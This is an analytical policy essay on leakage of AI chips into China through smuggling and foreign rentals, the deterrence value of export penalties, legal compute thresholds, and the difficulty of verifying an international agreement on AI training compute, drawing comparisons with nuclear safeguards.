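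**Liability after resale.** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he also maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules. Both statements can be true, because a supplier is generally not liable for a diversion if it had no "knowledge" of it. Deccan Chronicle's *Computers Being Smuggled With Our Chips* (2026) reports Huang's explanation that other companies build and supply the finished machines.

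Nvidia doesn't have to lose track of its chips this way. BIS could use the new country licences to require every buyer to report resales, admit inspectors, connect its chips to a landmark server, and pass the same duties on to the next owner. An owner that let its chips stop connecting would then be in breach, and BIS would not have to prove that anyone knew the chips were going to China.

**Penalties.** A smuggler compares the likely profit with the likely loss. Suppose a server costs 1 unit and sells in China for m. A smuggler who gets through gains m − 1, while one who is caught on the way loses the server and pays a fine of F. Smuggling stops paying when the chance of being caught reaches

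(m − 1) ÷ (m + F).

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can generally fine an offender up to twice the value of the transaction. In the table, that value is the factory price.

| Price in China, as a multiple of the factory price | Chance of capture needed, loss of server only | With a fine of twice the factory price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 5.5 | 82% | 60% |

In April 2026, a B300 server sold in Shenzhen for about 1.5 to 1.9 times its factory price. At those prices, catching a quarter of shipments and collecting the full fine would have been enough to make smuggling unprofitable on average. By early December the price was 5.5 times the factory price, and inspectors would have to catch three shipments in five to have the same effect. Smugglers share the markup with middlemen and freight agents, so each earns less than these prices suggest.

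They also assume that inspectors catch the smuggler before the sale. Most of the known cases were discovered months or years later, when the server was long gone. A smuggler who has already made 4.5 times the factory price can pay a fine of twice that price and still make a large profit, even if capture is certain. To deter such smugglers, courts would also have to confiscate the proceeds, which a shell company in Hong Kong may no longer have.

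Prison is a stronger deterrent than fines for people American police can arrest, since the maximum sentence is 20 years. For people they can't arrest, earlier detection would help more than larger fines. If an operator's chips stop reporting in the first week and an inspector visits in the second, BIS can at least stop the next shipment.

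## What leakage does to governance based on computing power

Governments control AI chips for two purposes. BIS wrote its chip controls for denial, which means preventing a rival from getting enough computing power to keep up. The EU's AI Act uses computing power for oversight, which means finding the developers that train the largest models and making them follow safety rules.

Denial depends mainly on total computing power, so it can still work despite some leakage. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100e in early 2026, or 14 per cent of the roughly 20 million that the leading chip designers had supplied worldwide. Without smuggling, their share would have been about 12 per cent.

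Oversight depends on tracking individual clusters. A regulator that could account for 98 per cent of those 20 million H100e would still be missing 400,000, enough for eight clusters of 50,000. Small leaks can also defeat a policy of denial when the aim is to keep a particular capability from a rival. A military laboratory that wants to adapt an open-weight model to analyse satellite pictures may need only a few servers, and C4ADS found Chinese institutes with defence ties buying restricted chips in roughly those quantities.

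A regulator may also know about a cluster without knowing who uses it or whose law applies. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, for example, involved an operator based in Singapore, and Malaysia doesn't require data centres to name their tenants. The EU could impose duties on the finished model if ByteDance offered it in Europe, but it would have to rely on the company's own account of how much computing went into it. Under BIS's November rule the operator would need a licence, but the rule does not require the customer to test its models for dangerous capabilities.

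Strict denial can make oversight harder, because it may push restricted companies from rented clusters to smuggled ones, which are harder to monitor. Stan reports that, according to GPU Mart, the November rule set off a surge in sales of B300s, with thousands going up for resale. It isn't clear where those chips are going. If data centres are selling chips they can no longer rent to Chinese tenants, and dealers take them to China, the rule will have made that computing power harder to find.

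### What one cluster can train

A developer needs surprisingly few chips to cross a legal threshold. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, give the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. A developer that runs 50,000 H100s at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, performs

50,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations.

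This cluster takes six days to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. An operator can rent 760 H100s to a Chinese company without reaching BIS's November limit. Those chips perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days and would take more than a year to reach 10^25.

Training a model with 10^25 floating-point operations, the EU's threshold, takes about 3,250 H100s running for 90 days. That is 0.5 per cent of Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China, and just over 1 per cent of the low end of its range. A leak too small to matter much to the effort to deny China computing power is therefore enough to train a model above the threshold.

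Smuggled chips don't automatically form a cluster, though. A dealer who sells ten eight-chip servers to each of fifty buyers has supplied 4,000 chips, but no buyer can train a model on all of them together. Blablová and Rahman make a similar point about Huawei's chips, which could in theory perform 10^28 operations a year but belong to dozens of competing developers. Rented chips are more likely to be in one place. The 36,000 chips in ByteDance's plan, if they are B200s, could perform about 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 25 times the EU's threshold.

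### Thresholds in law

The table converts the main legal thresholds into H100s, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and, for training runs, 40 per cent of peak speed. President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2025, California passed its law on the largest AI models.

| Rule | What it counts | Threshold | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
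| EU AI Act | Operations used to train a model | 10^25 | 3,250 for 90 days |
| California's 2025 law, and the revoked US order | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 | 32,500 for 90 days |
| The revoked US order | Peak operations per second of a networked cluster | 10^20 | 101,000 |
| BIS's November 2026 rule | Peak speed supplied to Chinese companies | 12 million TPP | 760 |

BIS's limit is more than 100 times lower than the revoked order's limit for clusters because the two rules have different purposes. A regulator looking for the largest developers can ignore anyone with a thousand chips, but an agency trying to deny computing power to China has to worry about the combined computing power of many small customers.

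All the thresholds for training runs depend on developers reporting their computing power honestly. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. A developer with an undisclosed cluster in a third country can leave that cluster out of its figures.

Fixed thresholds also go out of date. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A fixed threshold therefore captures more and more models, including some that are no longer remarkable. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26. At fivefold growth a year, the computing power that leading developers use for training also increases tenfold in about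 17 months.

Meanwhile, better training methods let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, so a dangerous model can eventually fall below the threshold. Suppose the operations needed halve every year. After three years, a model that once took 10^25 operations would take 1.25 × 10^24, and 760 H100s could train it in about seven weeks instead of over a year. Raising the threshold to ease the first problem would make this one worse.

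Training thresholds also don't cover the computing a model uses to answer questions, which IFP expects to account for up to two thirds of all AI computing in 2026. The EU's total includes fine-tuning and other work before release, but not this later use. A model can often solve harder problems if it works on them for longer. A company could also download Kimi K3, which takes at least 35 H100s to store, and fit up to 21 copies on a 760-chip cluster without training anything. BIS's limit on speed handles this better than the EU's limit on operations because it applies whether the customer is training a model or running one.

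### China's computing power by source

ChinaTalk published its estimate soon after the Super Micro indictment of March 2026. Its figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations, while those for legal imports and Chinese-made chips rely mostly on company reports and Epoch AI's data. The ranges are ChinaTalk's 90 per cent intervals.

| Source | Period | H100e | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
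| Legal imports | 2020 to early 2026 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | Mostly since 2024 | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | Early 2026 | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The range for the total runs from the sum of the low ends to the sum of the high ends. If the errors are independent, this is wider than a 90 per cent range, because all four estimates are unlikely to be too low at once. Nick Corvino, working separately for ChinaTalk, estimated how much computing Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also got about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but it could be luck because the ranges are so wide.

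A reader of the article pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If the official was counting 16-bit operations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million H100 equivalents inside China. If the figure refers to 8-bit operations, it equals only about 800,000 H100s.

Some of the chips counted as Chinese-made contain silicon dies made in Taiwan. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made more than 2 million of the dies used in Huawei's Ascend 910B and shipped them to Huawei's shell companies after the US controls began. TSMC says it complied with all regulations. ChinaTalk counts 600,000 910Bs and 650,000 910Cs, which contain about 1.9 million dies in all because each 910C combines two. TSMC could therefore have supplied nearly all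 of them. Chinese factories made some, so the true share is lower, but leakage clearly added to the number of domestic chips as well as smuggled ones.

The table leaves out the H200s that BIS began to license in 2026. About 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong in November awaiting China's import approval, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters report based on two anonymous sources. An H200 does as much arithmetic as an H100, so if China let them all in, the computing power inside the country would grow by a third. That is almost as much as Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in over two years.

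### Whether the controls have worked

**The controls have failed if their aim was to stop Chinese companies from training advanced models.** By ChinaTalk's median estimates, smuggled and rented chips supply 52 per cent of the computing power available to Chinese companies. Without those chips, China's share of the world's computing power would fall from 14 per cent to 7 per cent. Dealers in Shenzhen sell B300 servers openly, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scores close to Claude Fable 5 on some collections of benchmarks.

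The better comparison is with what those companies would have bought without the controls. IFP reports that by January 2026, when Washington opened a legal route, they had ordered more than two million H200s. Those chips would provide more computing power than ChinaTalk counts in all of China. Buyers who expect rationing often order more than they need, but even half that number would suggest the controls were holding back a great deal of demand.

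**Leaky controls still raise costs and limit scale.** A budget of $1 billion buys roughly 14,500 B300 chips at the factory server price, but fewer than 2,700 at the grey-market price of about $3 million a server, which is too few to reach 10^26 operations in 90 days. Buyers have also turned to worse hardware. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reports that servers with the five-year-old A100 tripled in price, to as much as $82,000, and that some buyers were repurposing gaming chips.

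American controls don't fully explain these prices. James also cites a customs freeze, and demand has grown everywhere. TechNews' *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that B300 servers more than doubled in price in the six months to June 2026 because Chinese companies kept buying despite the US crackdown. The argument was also much weaker for rented chips, at least until November. Tencent's deal in Japan cost $80,000 a chip over several years, without anything close to a smuggler's markup.

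The controls speed up Chinese chipmaking. A Chinese company that can't buy from Nvidia has to buy from someone else, which gives Huawei customers and money for research. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the Chinese market before the controls. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was lobbying for looser rules, said in May 2025 that its share had fallen to 50 per cent. The best Western chips were about ten times as fast as the best Chinese chips in 2018, but only three times as fast in 2025.

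However, much of that progress came before the 2022 controls, and Beijing had already identified chips as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan. The United States also restricts chipmaking machines, which holds back Chinese chipmakers. Blablová and Rahman report that less than half of the advanced chips made by SMIC, Huawei's main manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Developers used Western hardware to train more than 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips, but the limits on Chinese factories have kept chipmakers from meeting all of it.

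**Legal sales would remove the motive to smuggle.** A company that can buy a chip from Nvidia, with a warranty, has little reason to pay a smuggler several times as much. The January 2026 rule on H200s is a partial test of this claim.

### The H200 test

The rule, published in the Federal Register, covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200, at about 15,800 TPP, qualifies, but the B200 does not. Sales of a chip to China and Macau can't exceed half of that chip's sales to American users. An independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter has to certify that Chinese orders won't delay American ones.

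Several conditions help with oversight, including that the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely and that the applicant must list remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China or seven other countries. The list depends on the buyer telling the truth, but it at least gives investigators a name. BIS gets no such list for a smuggled chip.

Very few of the chips that BIS approved have reached the mainland.

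| Stage | Chips | Date | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered by Chinese companies | Over 2 million | By January 2026 | Press reports |
| Requested in licence applications | 3.4 million | Published November 2026 | Records released by Congress |
| Approved by BIS | Over 879,000 | December 2025 to May 2026 | Records released by Congress |
| Sold by Nvidia in one quarter | About 89,000 | Quarter ending 25 October | $2.4 billion of sales at $27,000 a chip |
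| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 | Early November | Two anonymous sources |
| Received by several large internet companies | About 10,000 each | Mostly autumn 2026 | One anonymous source |

The licence figures come from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) and cover both AMD and Nvidia chips. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the entries are marked "Approved, not shipped", so they don't count as deliveries. The sales figure is based on the reported Chinese price and on revenue from AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At that price, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, far more than Nvidia reported selling. Nvidia or its distributors may still own most of the Hong Kong stock,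 or the anonymously sourced figure may be wrong.

Beijing was the main obstacle to deliveries of Nvidia's H200, holding the chips back to reduce China's dependence on American technology. According to AsiaOne, officials told companies that they could have limited numbers of H200s for training but should prefer Chinese chips for running models. In Washington, Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. In July, Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible.

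The two governments' conditions also conflict. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's US-licensed allowance, which James understands to be up to 100,000 chips, has to stay outside the mainland. But BIS's January rule keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations abroad. Hong Kong may be one of the few places acceptable to both governments, since it lies outside the mainland but BIS treats it as part of China. That could help explain why so many chips are there.

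The smuggler's price for an H200 rose, when it should have fallen towards Nvidia's if legal sales had satisfied demand. By the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $880,000) in the mainland, about three times the price a year earlier and about four times the reported price of eight licensed chips. Some H200s were also reaching the mainland through middlemen and indirect routes. On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, which include the H200, to China. She did not give a reason.

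None of this refutes the argument for legal sales, because Chinese companies never got free access to the chips. Grey-market demand seemed to fall in July 2025, after the United States lifted the H20 ban. But the H200 episode shows that Washington alone can't remove the motive to smuggle, because Beijing's import limits also keep prices high and smugglers can profit from evading either government's restrictions.

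Legal sales of H200s would also leave demand for Blackwells. Smugglers were offering Blackwell servers for more than 20 million yuan each by the end of October. To remove the demand for Blackwells, the United States would have to license its best chips. Some Chinese companies have instead turned to large numbers of weaker chips. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which comply with the export rules and have a total list price of over $35 billion.

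Replacing smuggling with legal sales could give China more computing power than smuggling has. IFP estimates that the January rule could allow up to a million H200s into China. Their computing power would be one and a half times Epoch AI's median estimate of all that was smuggled through 2025. Making new H200s also uses scarce memory and factory capacity. IFP calculates that making 100,000 of them could delay 75,000 B200s for American customers, depriving the United States of 1.7 times the computing power that China gains. It found only weak evidence of such a loss from selling chips already in stock.

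Legal sales look better for oversight because BIS would know the buyer and have some say over remote users. But legally sold chips can still leak. The House committee's chairman says Nvidia asked to rely on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" for some of its licensed sales, though this is his reading of the applications and doesn't establish that anyone diverted a chip.

### What holds across the estimates

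China is well behind the United States in total computing power even if the smuggling and rental estimates are badly wrong. Using the highest figure in each of ChinaTalk's ranges, but replacing its top estimate for smuggling with Epoch AI's higher one of 1.6 million H100e, Chinese companies would have access to about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the world total. IFP estimates that roughly three quarters of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. American companies' much greater spending explains part of the gap. Only King's ceiling of 9 million rented H100e would change the conclusion, and she thinks the true figure is probably far lower.

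Even the lowest estimates for smuggled and rented chips come to about 790,000 H100e, enough for 15 clusters of 50,000. No plausible estimate therefore supports the idea that the controls have kept Chinese developers below the EU's threshold, or even California's, and a regulator that assumes they have will miss large training runs.

Leakage also supplies a large part of China's computing power on every estimate. The share is about a third if leakage is at the low end of its range and the other sources are at the high end, and more than three quarters if the reverse is true. It is much less certain that leakage supplies most of China's computing power. It is also unclear from the ranges whether China has more smuggled chips than legal imports, or whether its companies get more computing power from foreign data centres than from Chinese-made chips.

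## What leakage means for verifying an international agreement

Researchers have drafted several international agreements that would limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. The more detailed ones expect the United States and China to lead, since they have most of the chips and the leading developers. Neither would take the other's word, so inspectors would have to establish how many chips each country has and what the chips are doing. Smuggled chips and data centres in countries that stay outside the agreement make that harder.

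### What inspectors would have to show

In the scheme that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out, each state first declares its large data centres and what it uses them for. Inspectors then have to check four claims:

1. The chips really did the work that the state declared.
2. That work obeys the rules.
3. The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
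4. The state has no large data centre, and no large scattered collection of chips, that it left out.

A government that wanted to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to catch it. If inspectors would detect 95 per cent of cheating at declared sites but only 30 per cent of hidden sites, the government would build a hidden site and face a 30 per cent risk of detection. Better monitoring of declared sites would not raise that risk.

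Baker and colleagues describe six ways of gathering evidence. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. A determined state could probably get around the hardware methods today, whereas the methods that rely on people need less preparation. Monitoring equipment also cannot cover chips that inspectors have not found.

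### Why chips already diverted matter

Leakage mainly undermines the fourth claim. Inspectors would start from sales records. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect even secret government projects to appear in these records, because somebody must once have bought the chips through normal channels. But the records for a smuggled server may lead only to a shell company in Southeast Asia.

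A treaty can treat chips the same however they entered a country. If a university in Shanghai declares 40 smuggled H100s and lets inspectors see them, those chips are as well accounted for as any that Nvidia sold directly. But no outsider knows how many smuggled chips are in China, so outsiders can't tell whether its declaration is complete. The Chinese government may not know either, since private dealers sold many of the chips to private buyers.

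The United States and China would each suspect the other. If a chip dropped out of the records in Malaysia, Beijing would have to consider that an American agency might have it. Chinese inspectors would also have far more to check than American inspectors, because most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate how many AI chips are unaccounted for worldwide. Of 20.2 million chips (apparently H100e, since Epoch AI's total in that unit is about the same), Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a company. Koopmanschap and Barten think records could account for many of the other 4.5 million, which would leave about a million with no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, and Epoch AI's public catalogue of the largest data centres covered only 15 per cent of the chips. Governments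 could order known owners to disclose where the other chips are, but they can't do this for chips whose owners they haven't identified.

### What the proposals assume about existing chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that inspectors track chips instead of searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced AI chips, while the world has tens of thousands of data centres, most of which probably contain none of these chips. States would declare their chips and enter them in a register, and inspectors would check a random sample.

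This is a good plan for new chips, but Scher and Thiergart admit that millions of chips already exist and that, as far as they know, no one has tracked them centrally. They hope that new laws, intelligence work and the small number of chip companies would help locate "a significant fraction" of these. Elsewhere they write that governments can be confident if "nearly all" chips are accounted for, a much harder standard to meet.

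Baker and colleagues avoid part of the problem by excluding small clusters. Their scheme covers thousands of advanced chips working for several months, and they suggest that a treaty might set the threshold as high as hundreds of thousands. But a state that controlled 50,000 smuggled chips spread across a hundred buildings would still be breaking the rules, even though each building would look unimportant.

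Ansari assesses 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty needs most, such as meters inside the chip that count its operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites estimates that such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. In the meantime, existing chips would have to be replaced or fitted with extra equipment, and owners of smuggled servers are unlikely to come forward. Ansari sensibly argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof if inspectors can detect tampering, but this also only helps with chips that inspectors can examine.

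*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "pause button" that combines computing limits built into hardware, a global register, a chain of custody for every chip and caps on production. Koopmanschap and Barten later compared eight proposals, including this one, and listed no measures in it for finding hidden sites. Without such measures, a register lists only the chips that people report or that inspectors track from the factory.

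The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute deals with existing chips most directly. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility within 120 days. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move them. Monitoring would reach clusters of more than 10,000 H100 equivalents on the first day, 1,000 by the tenth and 100 by the hundredth, while finding all the smaller ones would take about two years. Because most chips are in large clusters, this order would cover most of them quickly.

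It would work much less well for a Shenzhen dealer's customers, who may never report their chips and whose names the manufacturers don't have. Scher and colleagues suggest paying owners to bring chips in. They also suggest that governments watch repair shops, which is a clever idea because Nvidia doesn't service diverted systems. An amnesty would help too, because a Chinese company won't declare smuggled servers if it expects to be put on the Entity List soon afterwards.

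### Finding a hidden site

If a chip is missing from the records, inspectors can still look for the building it is in, though how well that works depends on the building's size. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each cluster would need to reach two proposed limits on training, assuming H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations. Two of the other proposals in the comparison, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and by Anthony Aguirre, set the ban at 10^27.

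| Hidden cluster | What it looks like from outside | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Very large power supply and cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 H100e | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 H100e | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 100 H100e | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |

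**Satellite images.** A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. A cooling tower on a building that small is unusual, since only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. In one test, a program for recognising data centres from above found every site over 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a small sample, but the failure is easy to explain because a small data centre looks like many other buildings.

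A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which is unusual for an office but normal for a smelter, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors can therefore use utility records to list places to visit. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been turned into a data centre. A government that controls its utilities could falsify the records, but would find it harder to hide the power lines from satellites.

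**People.** Someone has to build the site, wire it, cool it and run the training. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87 per cent.

With 20 people, it is only 18 per cent. A government would also choose loyal staff and frighten them, so the real figures could be much lower. Whistleblowers are still among the few sources that can reveal a small site.

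**Unusual locations.** *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could hide clusters under the sea, and whether heat, sound or images would reveal them. It is unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres large enough to train a leading model, and an ordinary warehouse seems a more likely hiding place.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of about 10,000 H100e or more if nobody is trying to hide them. If a state is trying to hide its sites, they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think those near the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

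### A worked example: opening the inventory

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e of chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Suppose an agreement had begun then, China had declared 600,000 H100e of foreign chips that no sales record places in China, and inspectors had confirmed every one. If the top of the interval is right, another million H100e would still be missing. Recounting the declared chips wouldn't reduce that number, but the importers' and dealers' books might, and China could show good faith by opening them.

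Whether the remaining uncertainty matters depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. If the limit is 10^24 operations, about 325 H100s could reach it in 90 days. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the low estimate of 290,000, so inspectors could find 99.8 per cent of the smuggled chips and still miss enough for a prohibited training run. To reach 10^27 within a year, a state would have to gather about 80,000 H100s, more than a quarter of the low estimate or an eighth of the median, and get them working together. A government has more power to do this than any dealer because it can requisition the chips, but moving that many servers would give inspectors and spies far more to notice.

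Old chips also wear out. If a share r of the hidden stock fails each year and nobody replaces it, the stock after t years is

opening stock × (1 − r)^t.

There is no good measurement of r for smuggled chips, so the rates of 10 and 20 per cent in this table are only illustrations.

| Opening stock, H100e | After 5 years at 10% | After 5 years at 20% | After 10 years at 10% | After 10 years at 20% |
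|---|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 171,000 | 95,000 | 101,000 | 31,000 |
| 660,000 | 390,000 | 216,000 | 230,000 | 71,000 |
| 1,600,000 | 945,000 | 524,000 | 558,000 | 172,000 |

Even if 20 per cent of the chips failed each year, which is fast, the median stock would take 19 years to fall to 10,000. The true rate may be much lower. At the 0.45 per cent a year recorded at one American supercomputing centre, 96 per cent of the chips would still work after a decade. Smuggled chips probably fail more often because their owners get no support from Nvidia. Companies usually retire chips after a few years because newer ones are cheaper to run, but a state training a forbidden model might not care about the cost of electricity.

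Smuggling would also have to stop almost completely. If new chips reach hidden sites at a steady rate, the stock settles at the yearly inflow divided by r, the share of chips lost to wear each year. If that share is 20 per cent, keeping the stock below 10,000 H100e means letting in no more than 2,000 a year. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 480,000.

Meanwhile, the remaining chips become more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. A hidden stock that loses a fifth of its chips in a year could therefore do 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 times as much at the end of the year as at the start. This is partly why they want to restrict research on training methods as well as chips, which they admit is controversial and "normally a bad idea".

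Chinese-made chips add to the uncertainty that smuggled chips create in the opening inventory. ChinaTalk's range for Chinese-made chips is more than half a million H100e wide, and American sales records would do little to narrow it. Inspectors would need production records from Huawei and its manufacturers, including TSMC.

### Countries outside the agreement

A member of an agreement doesn't need to hide chips at home if it can rent them somewhere that inspectors can't go. Baker and colleagues warn that any state with large-scale AI computing power could misuse it or rent it to a member, and they want commitments from all such states. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires each member to stop forbidden training by anyone within its jurisdiction. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary is arguably within Malaysia's jurisdiction rather than China's. If Malaysia had not joined,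 inspectors would have no right to enter the data center there, and the customer could send the finished model home in a few hours.

The draft would make members refuse, by default, to sell chips to non-members. That would limit the growth of non-members' chip stocks but leave the chips they already have. In Malaysia, for example, people in the industry think about half of the data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Refusing to join could also become more profitable as other countries sign up, because the few remaining places to train a forbidden model could charge more.

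An agreement between Washington and Beijing would change the politics of Southeast Asia, because countries like Malaysia wouldn't have to take sides if both powers asked for the same thing. A country that still refused would risk losing access to new chips and spare parts, as well as trade with its two largest partners. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to join under such pressure. That seems plausible for countries that depend on trade, but less so for North Korea.

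Inspections don't always require formal membership in a treaty. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet it accepts international inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked nuclear inspection body. Any chip agreement would need a similar arrangement with Taiwan, because Taiwan makes most AI chips.

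Third countries could even help. Scher and colleagues mention the idea of moving important AI hardware to a third country that could confiscate it if its owner left the agreement, though they do not adopt this in their draft. Singapore or the United Arab Emirates might welcome the business. The host would need to resist pressure from both powers, and each power would need to believe that the host could do so.

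### What nuclear inspectors learned

The best-known nuclear smuggling network used some of the same places. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment work, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. His associates ran companies in Dubai, where goods could change owners and paperwork before being shipped elsewhere. A company in Malaysia made centrifuge parts for Libya and said it had thought they were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003, Western governments acting on intelligence diverted the ship BBC China to Italy and found the parts on board. The Super Micro indictment alleges similar methods, including a legitimate-looking buyer, a false end use and a stop in a trading hub.

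The IAEA learned after the 1991 Gulf War that watching declared sites was not enough. Inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while they were checking its declared nuclear material. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it report much more, including their production of centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for traces of nuclear material. But the protocol needs each country's consent, and Iran has twice stopped applying it.

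UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004 soon after Khan's confession, addressed the middlemen. It requires every UN member to control exports, transit, transshipment and re-exports of materials related to weapons of mass destruction, as well as their end users. Countries must write their own laws to carry it out, which can be slow. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act six years later, in 2010. The act fits AI chips awkwardly because it focuses on weapons of mass destruction.

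A similar resolution would require every state, including those that had not joined the main agreement, to license the transit and re-export of chips. The United States and China can each veto it, so they would have to reach a deal first.

Nuclear inspectors have also had to check an opening inventory. South Africa secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then gave the IAEA its operating records and access to its sites, and inspectors found no sign that its declared inventory was incomplete. After North Korea made its first declaration in 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that the country had separated more plutonium than it had admitted, and it refused the extra inspections that could have settled the matter.

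Those samples point to a difference that favours chip smugglers. Plutonium carries chemical evidence of how and when somebody made it, while an H100 that has trained a forbidden model looks like any other H100. Several other differences matter:

- **Remote use.** A country can't enrich uranium by logging in to somebody else's centrifuges, but it can train a model that way.
- **The amount that matters.** Physics sets a minimum amount of plutonium for a bomb, while the number of chips needed for a dangerous model falls as training methods improve.
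- **Scale.** The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared facilities with over 1,400 cameras. An estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite puts the number of data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, at 10,000 to 30,000.
- **Copying.** Inspectors who find a secret bomb can take it away. A model may already be on a thousand other computers.

Chips are easier to control than plutonium in some ways. Inspectors can tell one chip from another by its cryptographic key, and very few companies can make them. Chips such as the H100 also wear out long before plutonium-239 would lose half its atoms, which takes about 24,000 years.

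### Why consent changes the problem

The United States writes its export rules without asking China, so China has no reason to help enforce them, and it gains computing power when smugglers evade them. An agreement would give China some reason to cooperate, because it could inspect American data centres only if it did. Both countries would still gain from keeping a secret reserve of computing power.

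Moving from export controls to a treaty could be awkward. A complete Chinese declaration would name the companies that hold smuggled chips and might reveal who supplied them. While the export controls remain, American prosecutors could use that information. China would probably want a promise that they won't, which Congress might dislike because it would protect people who broke American law.

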